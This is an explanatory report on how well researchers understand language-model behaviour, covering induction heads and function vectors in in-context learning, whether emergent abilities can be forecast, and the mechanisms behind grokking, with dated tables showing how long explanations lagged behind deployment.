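Meanwhile, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had taken the opposite approach by analyzing the internal mechanisms of trained language models. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from different earlier positions. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported that transformers with just two attention layers form "induction heads", their name for heads that continue a pattern that has appeared before.

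Take the nonsense text "mip dax wug mip". A model with an induction head will predict "dax", in these steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position the word before it. The position of "dax" now also holds the information "after mip", and the position of "wug" holds "after dax".
2. At the final "mip", the induction head compares "mip" with this added information. The position of "dax" matches, so it gets most of the attention.
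3. The induction head copies "dax" from there to the output, which makes "dax" more probable as the next word.

The rule works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred in training. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't follow it, because the position of "dax" holds no information about "mip" until an earlier layer adds it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text (a token is a word or word fragment), since a model that makes good use of earlier text should predict late tokens more easily than early ones.

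In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and the models' predictions changed as this mechanism would suggest. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

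To test whether the heads were the cause, Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that a single layer could form induction heads, and one-layer models then gained the ability they had lacked. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. The group did not remove heads from its largest models and described the evidence there as correlational. Many researchers still came to treat induction heads as the explanation for few-shot learning in general.

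### Function vectors and a different answer

In 2023, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues found another candidate explanation. When a model reads examples of a task, certain attention heads produce a pattern of activations that represents the task, called a function vector. Researchers can record this vector and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples to make the model do the task.

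Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in February 2025. They used 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. Each head got two scores. The induction score was the share of its attention that went to the right place in a repeated random sequence. For the function vector score, they shuffled the answers among a prompt's examples, then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task:

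score = support for the right answer with the replacement − support without it

In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, since function vector heads usually had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads.

In the main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads and measured its accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. They disabled a head by replacing its output with an average that carried no information about the particular prompt, and they used random heads as a comparison. Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy, and disabling function vector heads lowered it more. They then repeated the test, but when disabling one kind of head they left alone any that also ranked high as the other kind. In models with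 more than a billion weights, disabling the remaining induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling the remaining function vector heads still caused a serious drop, and the gap between the two kinds widened as models grew.

Earlier work had pointed to induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the choice of metric. The difference in loss between early and late tokens measures how much a model benefits from earlier text of any kind, while few-shot accuracy measures whether it can do a task after seeing examples. In models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads hurt the loss difference more, and removing function vector heads hurt accuracy more. Olsson and colleagues had therefore explained a related phenomenon, rather than the few-shot learning that Yin and Steinhardt tested and OpenAI's 2020 product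 depended on.

The related scores had also misled people. In 2023, for instance, Bansal and colleagues reported that few-shot accuracy fell when they removed induction heads from a model with 66 billion weights. Without a control for the overlap, such a result may reflect heads that do both jobs. The remaining reason was that most of the detailed work used small models, and in the smallest model here, with 70 million weights, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

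Induction heads may still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function vector heads became strong only around step 16,000. Many of them had begun as induction heads, and no function vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction heads help the model develop function vector heads, but nobody has tested this by blocking induction heads during training.

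This is fairly good evidence for the mechanism, because removing the function vector heads impairs in-context learning, and adding the vectors to prompts with shuffled answers restores most of the lost accuracy in nearly all the models. But the largest model tested was 25 times smaller than GPT-3, and the experiments don't show how the heads compute the vector from the examples.

### Forecasting when induction heads form

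If a mechanism is well understood, it should be possible to predict when it will appear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for induction heads:

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, with T = e^13.26

N is the number of training tokens that a model has processed when induction heads form. B is the batch size, the number of text sequences in each training step, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024:

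- T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000
- 16^0.63 ≈ 5.74
- 1,024^0.38 ≈ 13.9
- N ≈ 574,000 × 5.74 × 13.9 ≈ 46 million tokens

Each step processes 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should form after about 2,800 steps. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986, across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size made no significant difference, but the text did, because the heads need enough repeated word pairs to form. In one experiment, they formed only if pairs recurred often enough and the second word reliably followed the first. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency.

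A developer knows B and C before training starts, so the formula can forecast when one internal part will appear. Few-shot accuracy may start to improve at roughly that time, but the formula doesn't predict how accurate the finished model will be, on which tasks, or when function vector heads will form. It is also untested at the scale of GPT-3, because Aoyama and colleagues trained models of only up to 350 million weights and relied on published models above that size.

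The formula doesn't carry over to every kind of training data, either. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a minimal two-layer transformer, training time grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context therefore makes training take four times as long, whereas under the formula it cuts the number of steps by about a third. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study. Longer stretches of natural text contain more repeated pairs, which help, and more distractions, which hurt. In artificial tasks, the distractions can have the larger effect.

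A formula for when the change happens also doesn't explain why it is abrupt. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, derived an explanation for half of the mechanism, the copying of the previous word. In their one-layer model, attention spread evenly over the text competes with attention fixed on the previous word. With softmax attention, the preferred solution jumps from the first to the second at a certain amount of training data (about 300 sequences in their example), much as water freezes at a certain temperature. With linear attention, the simplification behind the gradient descent proofs, the copying pattern develops gradually instead. Lavie and colleagues add that the ability to predict capabilities such as in-context learning "lags far behind" the ability to predict loss.

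### Joining the accounts

By 2025, researchers had proposed a theory of what the model infers, identified a calculation that attention could perform, and found two kinds of attention head in real models. Brown and colleagues' original question, whether models learn tasks or recognise them, was still open.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that the same small transformer may use either of two strategies. They trained models on a fixed set of artificial tasks, such as estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. A model can work out which of the training urns it is seeing, or it can estimate the mix afresh from the balls drawn, which also works for a new urn. A greater variety of training tasks favoured fresh estimation, while longer training could push a model back towards recognition. The group predicted the models' outputs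 almost perfectly with a Bayesian formula that weighs each strategy's fit to the data against its complexity, including under conditions they hadn't used to fit the formula. This meets the standard for a forecast, though only for toy tasks.

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) brought function vectors into the same theory. As in the Bayesian account, the network has to infer a hidden quantity behind the examples, such as w in the regression problem. Each attention layer adds up a few measurements of that quantity over all the examples, with the same kind of sum as in the gradient descent account. The function vector is the running record of the results. Between attention layers, the transformer's feedforward blocks, which process each position separately, use this record to select what the next attention layer measures.

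The procedure resembles a game of twenty questions, where asking in sequence helps only if earlier answers affect what is worth asking next. In theory, one layer does as well as many when the hidden quantity follows a bell curve, because the earlier answers don't affect the later questions. Extra layers help when the possibilities branch like a tree, because each answer determines which branch to check next. A tree with ten levels of branching has 1,023 branching points, but a network that follows one path needs to check only ten. Small trained transformers behaved as predicted, and when Raj and Reddy altered the intermediate record, the information that later layers collected changed with it. This work again used regression problems and a form of linear attention, so it is still unknown whether large language models build their function vectors this way.

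### The dates

The lags below run from June 2020, when OpenAI's customers began to rely on in-context learning. GPT-2 already had a weak form of it in 2019, and counting from then would add about a year to each lag. There is no date for a fix, because customers wanted the behaviour.

The date used here for a tested mechanism is that of the first published intervention in a model close to GPT-3's size, by Bansal and colleagues. Their study lacked a control that Yin and Steinhardt later added, and requiring it would make the date more than a year and a half later. The lag is zero if a description counts as an explanation, and more than six years if an explanation must provide a usable forecast of accuracy.

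| Event | Date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of a weak form (GPT-2) | 2019 | – |
| Description (Brown and colleagues) | May 2020 | 0 |
| Deployment (GPT-3, through OpenAI's commercial service) | June 2020 | – |
| Theory of what the model infers, without a mechanism (Xie and colleagues) | November 2021 | +1.4 |
| Small-model mechanism: induction heads (Elhage and colleagues) | December 2021 | +1.5 |
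| Small-model mechanism: gradient descent (von Oswald and colleagues) | December 2022 | +2.5 |
| Tested mechanism, without a control for overlap (Bansal and colleagues) | by July 2023 | at most +3.1 |
| Tested mechanism, with the control, in models of up to 7 billion weights (Yin and Steinhardt) | February 2025 | +4.7 |
| Forecast of when induction heads form (Aoyama and colleagues) | November 2025 | +5.4 |
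| Reliable forecast of a new model's few-shot accuracy | None by December 2026 | at least +6.5 |

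## Were sudden jumps in ability foreseen or explained before release?

GPT-3 could do some tasks that its smaller versions could hardly do. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models perform near chance on it and larger ones perform well above chance. They have argued since 2022 about whether such abilities really appear suddenly. Companies were already selling models with these abilities by then.

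### The claim

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a language model's loss falls smoothly, along a curve described by scaling laws, as developers add weights, data and computing power. But the score on a particular task may stay flat through several model sizes and then rise sharply. Their clearest example came from OpenAI's 2020 tests of GPT-3 on three-digit addition. Versions with under 6 billion weights were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

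Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which is the definition most researchers now use. They added that such an ability therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They plotted scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion weights), and Google's LaMDA did so until about 10²³ (68 billion weights), so the threshold for the same task differed between models.

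Another of their curves shows results on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3 processes text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model that processes it in both. Google's later model PaLM also processes text in one direction, but it beat chance at 540 billion weights, so the suggested change wasn't needed to beat chance.

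Of these models, only GPT-3 was in public use, through OpenAI's paid service. Its customers could therefore use a model that showed the jump in arithmetic, but not one that showed the jump on Word in Context.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

In April 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that the test gives credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent,

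exact answers = p^L

wrong tokens per answer = L × (1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Exact answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If per-token accuracy, p, rises smoothly with model size, the share of exact answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. GPT-3's addition scores fit this pattern quite well. If we assume for simplicity that each answer takes four tokens, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-token accuracies of about 32%, 53% and 95%.

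Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 0.1% of answers exactly right will probably score zero on 200 questions, so a reader of the chart will conclude it can't do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact answers, the same outputs showed gradual improvement. When they added test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, both of which give no partial credit. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

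Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument that scoring can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, they found that small models' loss on the right answer improved even though their scores hadn't moved. They thought hidden improvement was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only picks a category.

The choice of a gentler measure needs a defence too. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. People who use a model for sums want the exact answer, and for them GPT-3 went from useless to fairly useful between one size and the next. That change in usefulness was sudden, even though the mirage argument shows that it needn't reflect a sudden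 change in the model.

### Whether the jump is real

The debate often conflates whether a jump in ability is real, whether anyone can predict it, and what changes inside the model. These are separate questions. For example, how abrupt a change is doesn't determine whether it can be predicted. Water freezes abruptly at a known temperature, while a share price may move in small steps that nobody can forecast.

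In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remain under a continuous measure, which suggests that harsh scoring doesn't cause all of them. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same data, and plotted scores on 12 tests against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two of maths word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

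Du and colleagues still found the exam threshold when they measured the probability of the right answer, a continuous metric. Past the threshold, though, performance rose above chance gradually rather than in a sudden jump.

Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Du and colleagues warn that a lower score doesn't always mean a better model. With four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it 70% (and the rest 10% each) averages 1.02. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps disappear, and some of that smoothness could come from LaMDA spreading its probabilities more evenly.

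Berti and colleagues describe further evidence for thresholds. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models below a certain size memorised almost none of them. The transition appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused it.

Chance also affects whether a jump appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on tasks such as addition, changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned the general rule and models that had not. If 30% of runs at some size score 90% and the rest score 5%, the average is about 30%, though no single model scores close to that. As size increases, the share of successful runs rises smoothly, but a curve drawn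 through one model per size may show a sharp jump or a straight line, depending on the seeds. A developer that trains its largest model only once sees just one of the possible results at that size.

The strongest evidence against sudden jumps comes from Sun and Wang, whose work the survey also covers. They analysed two sets of public models, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling so many different models could hide jumps, though, because models that jump at different sizes produce a smooth curve when averaged.

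Harsh scoring probably explains much of the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores, but it can't explain every such jump. A chapter on the subject in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, still describes the suddenness as contested.

### Whether anyone can forecast it

The best-known advance forecast of an ability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its score on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. It used only models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and fitted

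−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are constants. Suppose that the left side is 2 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The typical pass rate is then e^(−2), or 14%. With a thousand times the compute, the left side is 2 ÷ 2³ = 0.25 and the pass rate is e^(−0.25), or 78%.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were very accurate for the group whose results it shows and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. This is a real forecast, but the method requires every small model to solve each problem at least occasionally, so it cannot predict an ability that small models seem to lack altogether.

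Letting small models try a problem many more times can give earlier warning of an ability. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), models with up to 200 million weights never solved one hard HumanEval problem. A model with 500 million weights solved it about once in 1,600 attempts, and one with 1.5 billion about once in 123. All of them would have scored zero on an ordinary test. Repeated sampling gives this warning only once the success rate is high enough to measure.

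OpenAI also reported a case where simple extrapolation failed. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a gamble was sensible given what the gambler knew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

A year later, the three authors of the mirage paper helped to explain why. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed a multiple-choice score through its calculation:

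1. The model gives the right answer some probability, out of everything it could possibly write.
2. The test compares this with the probabilities of the wrong options.
3. The model gets a point if the right option has the highest probability, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 3%, but also raises one wrong option from 1% to 4%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer a higher probability. To forecast the score, a developer must therefore also forecast the probabilities of the wrong options, which scaling laws for loss don't predict.

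The group tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the probability at step 1 tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% after step 2 and fell further after step 3. Using the Brier score didn't make results predictable again, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. So a curve can look smooth under a continuous measure even when the next model's score is hard to forecast.

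Forecasts in 2025 and 2026 had mixed success. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to judge, or improved suddenly. The setup also mattered. One common-sense test gave an irregular curve in one study and a smooth curve in another that used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

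Forecasts are also less reliable when the target model uses far more compute than the models they are based on. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tried to predict the performance of a 12-billion-weight model from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful if some of those models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and unreliable otherwise. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models with a thousandth of its compute, but on problems it had selected for the purpose.

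Some results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a formula based on training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained to forecast other networks' scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. However, the network needs earlier accuracy results as input, and its average error could be under 2 points even if it missed one task by 80 points, as long as its other forecasts were nearly exact.

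*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and New York University, probably gives the fairest picture of a developer's position. Lourie and colleagues accept that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody could have named those abilities beforehand. A developer can therefore tell roughly what a new model will do if an older one has already reached that loss. The most advanced models have a lower loss than any before them, so developers have no older model to compare them with.

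On the published evidence, developers can forecast loss well, and can forecast scores on familiar benchmarks moderately well from models not much smaller than the new one. They can't reliably forecast new abilities. A forecast also covers only what somebody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

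### What changes inside the model

Scores can't settle this question. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the change in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. Pythia is a public family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training.

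In one task, the model is given the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models usually learned it earlier. In a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model. At the same point, certain attention heads shifted from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the relevant earlier tokens, much as induction heads do.

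To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the attention patterns from just after it into the copy of the model from just before it. Transplanting the patterns of 16 heads was enough to recover most of the ability. Apparently, the rest of the network had already learned most of what it needed, and attention was limiting its performance. They got similar results on three more tasks, including working out who received something in a sentence with several names.

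This is good evidence about what changes, and it suggests that size helps because larger models find the patterns sooner and more reliably. But the tasks are very simple, and the largest model had about 1/400 as many weights as GPT-3. Nobody has shown that three-digit addition or exam questions depend on a similar bottleneck. Berti and colleagues note that researchers have begun to find mechanisms for a handful of abilities, while most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested.

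Some scientists think the word "emergence" has drawn attention to the wrong thing. In June 2025, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in a test score is not what the term means in the study of complex systems. Engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and speed without tracking any molecules. Fluid behaviour is emergent because this simpler description works, whether or not the behaviour appeared abruptly. By the same standard, a language model's skill at addition would be emergent if the network had formed compact internal variables that explain and predict its answers, so that a researcher could ignore the individual weights.

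They add that claims of emergence need stricter evidence for language models than for water. Water molecules are simple and alike, and their collective behaviour arises without anyone building it in. Training adjusts every weight in a model separately on vast amounts of human text, so an impressive ability may just be something the network was trained to do. Ability alone doesn't show emergence, since a pocket calculator is also good at sums and isn't called emergent.

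The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite view. We fully understand the simple arithmetic each artificial neuron does, but in practice nobody can work out from it what a large network will be able to do. Havlík argues that this makes the abilities genuinely emergent and explains how people can achieve "creation without understanding". But this test depends partly on what we know. If researchers learned to derive a model's abilities from its parts, the abilities would stop being emergent even though the model hadn't changed. Krakauer and colleagues' test is more useful for dating an explanation, because it requires something researchers can find, and finding it would come close to having a tested mechanism.

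### The dates

The lags below are measured from June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. OpenAI had already described the jump in arithmetic in its own results by then. Nobody seems to have predicted such jumps in language models before GPT-3, though the general idea that larger systems can behave in new ways goes back at least to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. This section lists no fix because an ability is not in itself a fault.

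OpenAI made its forecast for GPT-4 before releasing the model, so the forecast's lag would be negative if measured from the release. The forecast covered only problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve.

| Event | Date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and description of one jump, in arithmetic (Brown and colleagues) | May 2020 | 0 |
| Deployment (GPT-3, through OpenAI's commercial service) | June 2020 | – |
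| General description (Ganguli and colleagues) | February 2022 | +1.7 |
| Definition and catalogue (Wei and colleagues) | June 2022 | +2.0 |
| Forecast of a coding score, partial (OpenAI) | by March 2023 | at most +2.8 |
| Explanation of some jumps by the scoring, without a mechanism (Schaeffer and colleagues) | April 2023 | +2.9 |
| Small-model mechanism, for a few simple tasks (Baherwani and colleagues) | June 2026 | +6.0 |
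| Tested mechanism for most of the catalogued abilities | None by December 2026 | at least +6.5 |
| Reliable forecast of which new abilities a model will have | None by December 2026 | at least +6.5 |

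## What does grokking show about puzzles found in the laboratory?

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Like an emergent ability, it appears as a sudden jump in a score, but with longer training instead of a larger network. Researchers found it in tiny laboratory networks doing arithmetic and explained much of it within two years. Whether that counts as understanding before deployment depends on whether grokking happens in deployed models.

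### The finding

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers at OpenAI to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. Power and colleagues mostly used 97. Their networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from the equations.

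In the best-known experiment, the task was division modulo 97. The network trained on half of the roughly 9,300 possible equations and was tested on the other half.

| Training steps | Accuracy on training equations | Accuracy on unseen equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | about chance (1%) |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | just starting to rise |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

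Anyone who had stopped training at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and learned no rule. The loss on unseen equations rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps.

The delay depended on the amount of data. On another task, with 25% to 30% of the table used for training, removing 1% of the data lengthened the typical time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracies rose roughly together. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

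### The circuit for modular addition

A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers a and b modulo p, where p was 113. It does so by rotating around a circle:

1. The first layer turns a into the pair cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which is a position on a circle, and does the same for b. The whole number k, called a frequency, sets how far around the circle each step from one number to the next goes.
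2. The middle layers combine the two positions into the position for a + b, using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for sines.
3. The last layer gives every possible answer c a score, which is approximately a weighted sum over a few frequencies. Leaving out the weights,

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. This happens at every frequency when c is the right remainder. Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, with frequencies 1 and 2. For c = 2, the angle at frequency 1 is 2π × 7/7, exactly one turn, so the cosine is 1. For c = 3, that angle is 2π × 6/7, and the cosine is 0.62.

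| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency would be enough to identify the right answer, but the second widens that answer's lead over the runners-up from 0.38 to 1.60. The wider lead matters more when p is large. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the runners-up would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies.

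They tested this account by removing parts of the output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had apparently been slightly harmful.

Knowing the circuit also let them watch it form. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies and measured how much the network's performance on its training examples fell. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training examples and didn't use these frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its test accuracy hardly changed. Then, up to about step 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy rose sharply. The jump therefore came at the end of a long, gradual change that the usual scores didn't reveal.

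The explanation covers less than it might seem to. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn to add by a different algorithm. Multiplication remained unexplained until June 2026, when *The Discrete-Log Clock* showed that a transformer turns it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Since 5 = 3⁵ and 4 = 3⁴, their product is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six, so this equals 3³, or 6. Power and colleagues had pointed out this equivalence in 2022, but later researchers analysed the network with the frequencies that suit addition, and their results looked messy.

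### Why generalization comes late

The circuit explains how the network gets the right answer, but not why it memorises first. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network learns two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. The memorising circuit is quicker to learn, but it needs larger weights with every extra example, while the generalising circuit does not. Once both exist, weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights.

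Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general rule costs 1,000 units of weight and each memorised example costs one. With 3,000 examples the rule is cheaper, so the network should eventually switch to it. With 500 examples memorising is cheaper, and the network should never switch. Varma and colleagues drew two new predictions from this:

- **Ungrokking.** A network that has already generalized should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of its data. It did. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero below a certain dataset size, and that size was the same for every strength of weight decay, as predicted.
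- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, some networks might settle on a mixture of both circuits. This happened clearly in at least 6 of 200 runs, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy. The theory allowed this result but didn't require it.

These results are impressive because nobody had reported either effect before. But the theory depends on weight decay, and the division experiment that made grokking famous used none. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay, and they suspect that gradient descent has some similar built-in bias toward efficient circuits. They also leave open why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn.

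Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offered an answer a month later. A network can fit its data in a "lazy" way, in which its weights barely move and it simply recombines the features it had at the start:

output ≈ starting output + slope × (change in weights)

The network may later learn new features that suit the task, and it generalizes only after that. For a quadratic formula with 100 inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of 100² = 10,000 examples to generalize, while one that learns features needs on the order of 100. If the number of examples is between these two, a network that starts lazy can fit them long before it generalizes.

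Kumar and colleagues controlled the laziness by multiplying the network's output by a single number. Raising that number lengthened the delay, and lowering it made the delay disappear, including in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. They also produced grokking with no weight decay while the overall size of the weights increased, which counts against any theory in which the weights must shrink. The two accounts are partly compatible, since slow feature learning could explain why the generalizing circuit arrives late. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) goes further and treats grokking as the result of a badly chosen starting point.

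The delay can also occur without a change of features. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found it in a linear model, which has no features to learn. In their model, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes first pull it the wrong way, and it recovers very slowly.

### How long the delay lasts

None of this predicts how many steps a particular network will need. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, called that question unresolved in March 2026 and proposed a formula:

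delay ≈ constant × ln(M/G) ÷ (η × λ)

M is the sum of the squared weights when the network has just memorized its data, G is the same sum after it generalizes, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. On this account, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction per step, and the delay is the time the sum takes to fall from M to G. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and M twenty times G, the formula gives a delay of ln(20) ÷ (0.001 × 1) ≈ 3,000 steps, times the constant, and halving λ doubles it.

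The formula fitted 293 training runs well. Forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were off by 34.6% on average, which is accurate enough to decide roughly how long to wait. Truong and colleagues also claim to prove that grokking requires the weights to shrink, but their proof assumes weight decay. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the formula gives an infinite delay. But the original division network grokked after about a million steps, so the formula probably applies to only one kind of grokking.

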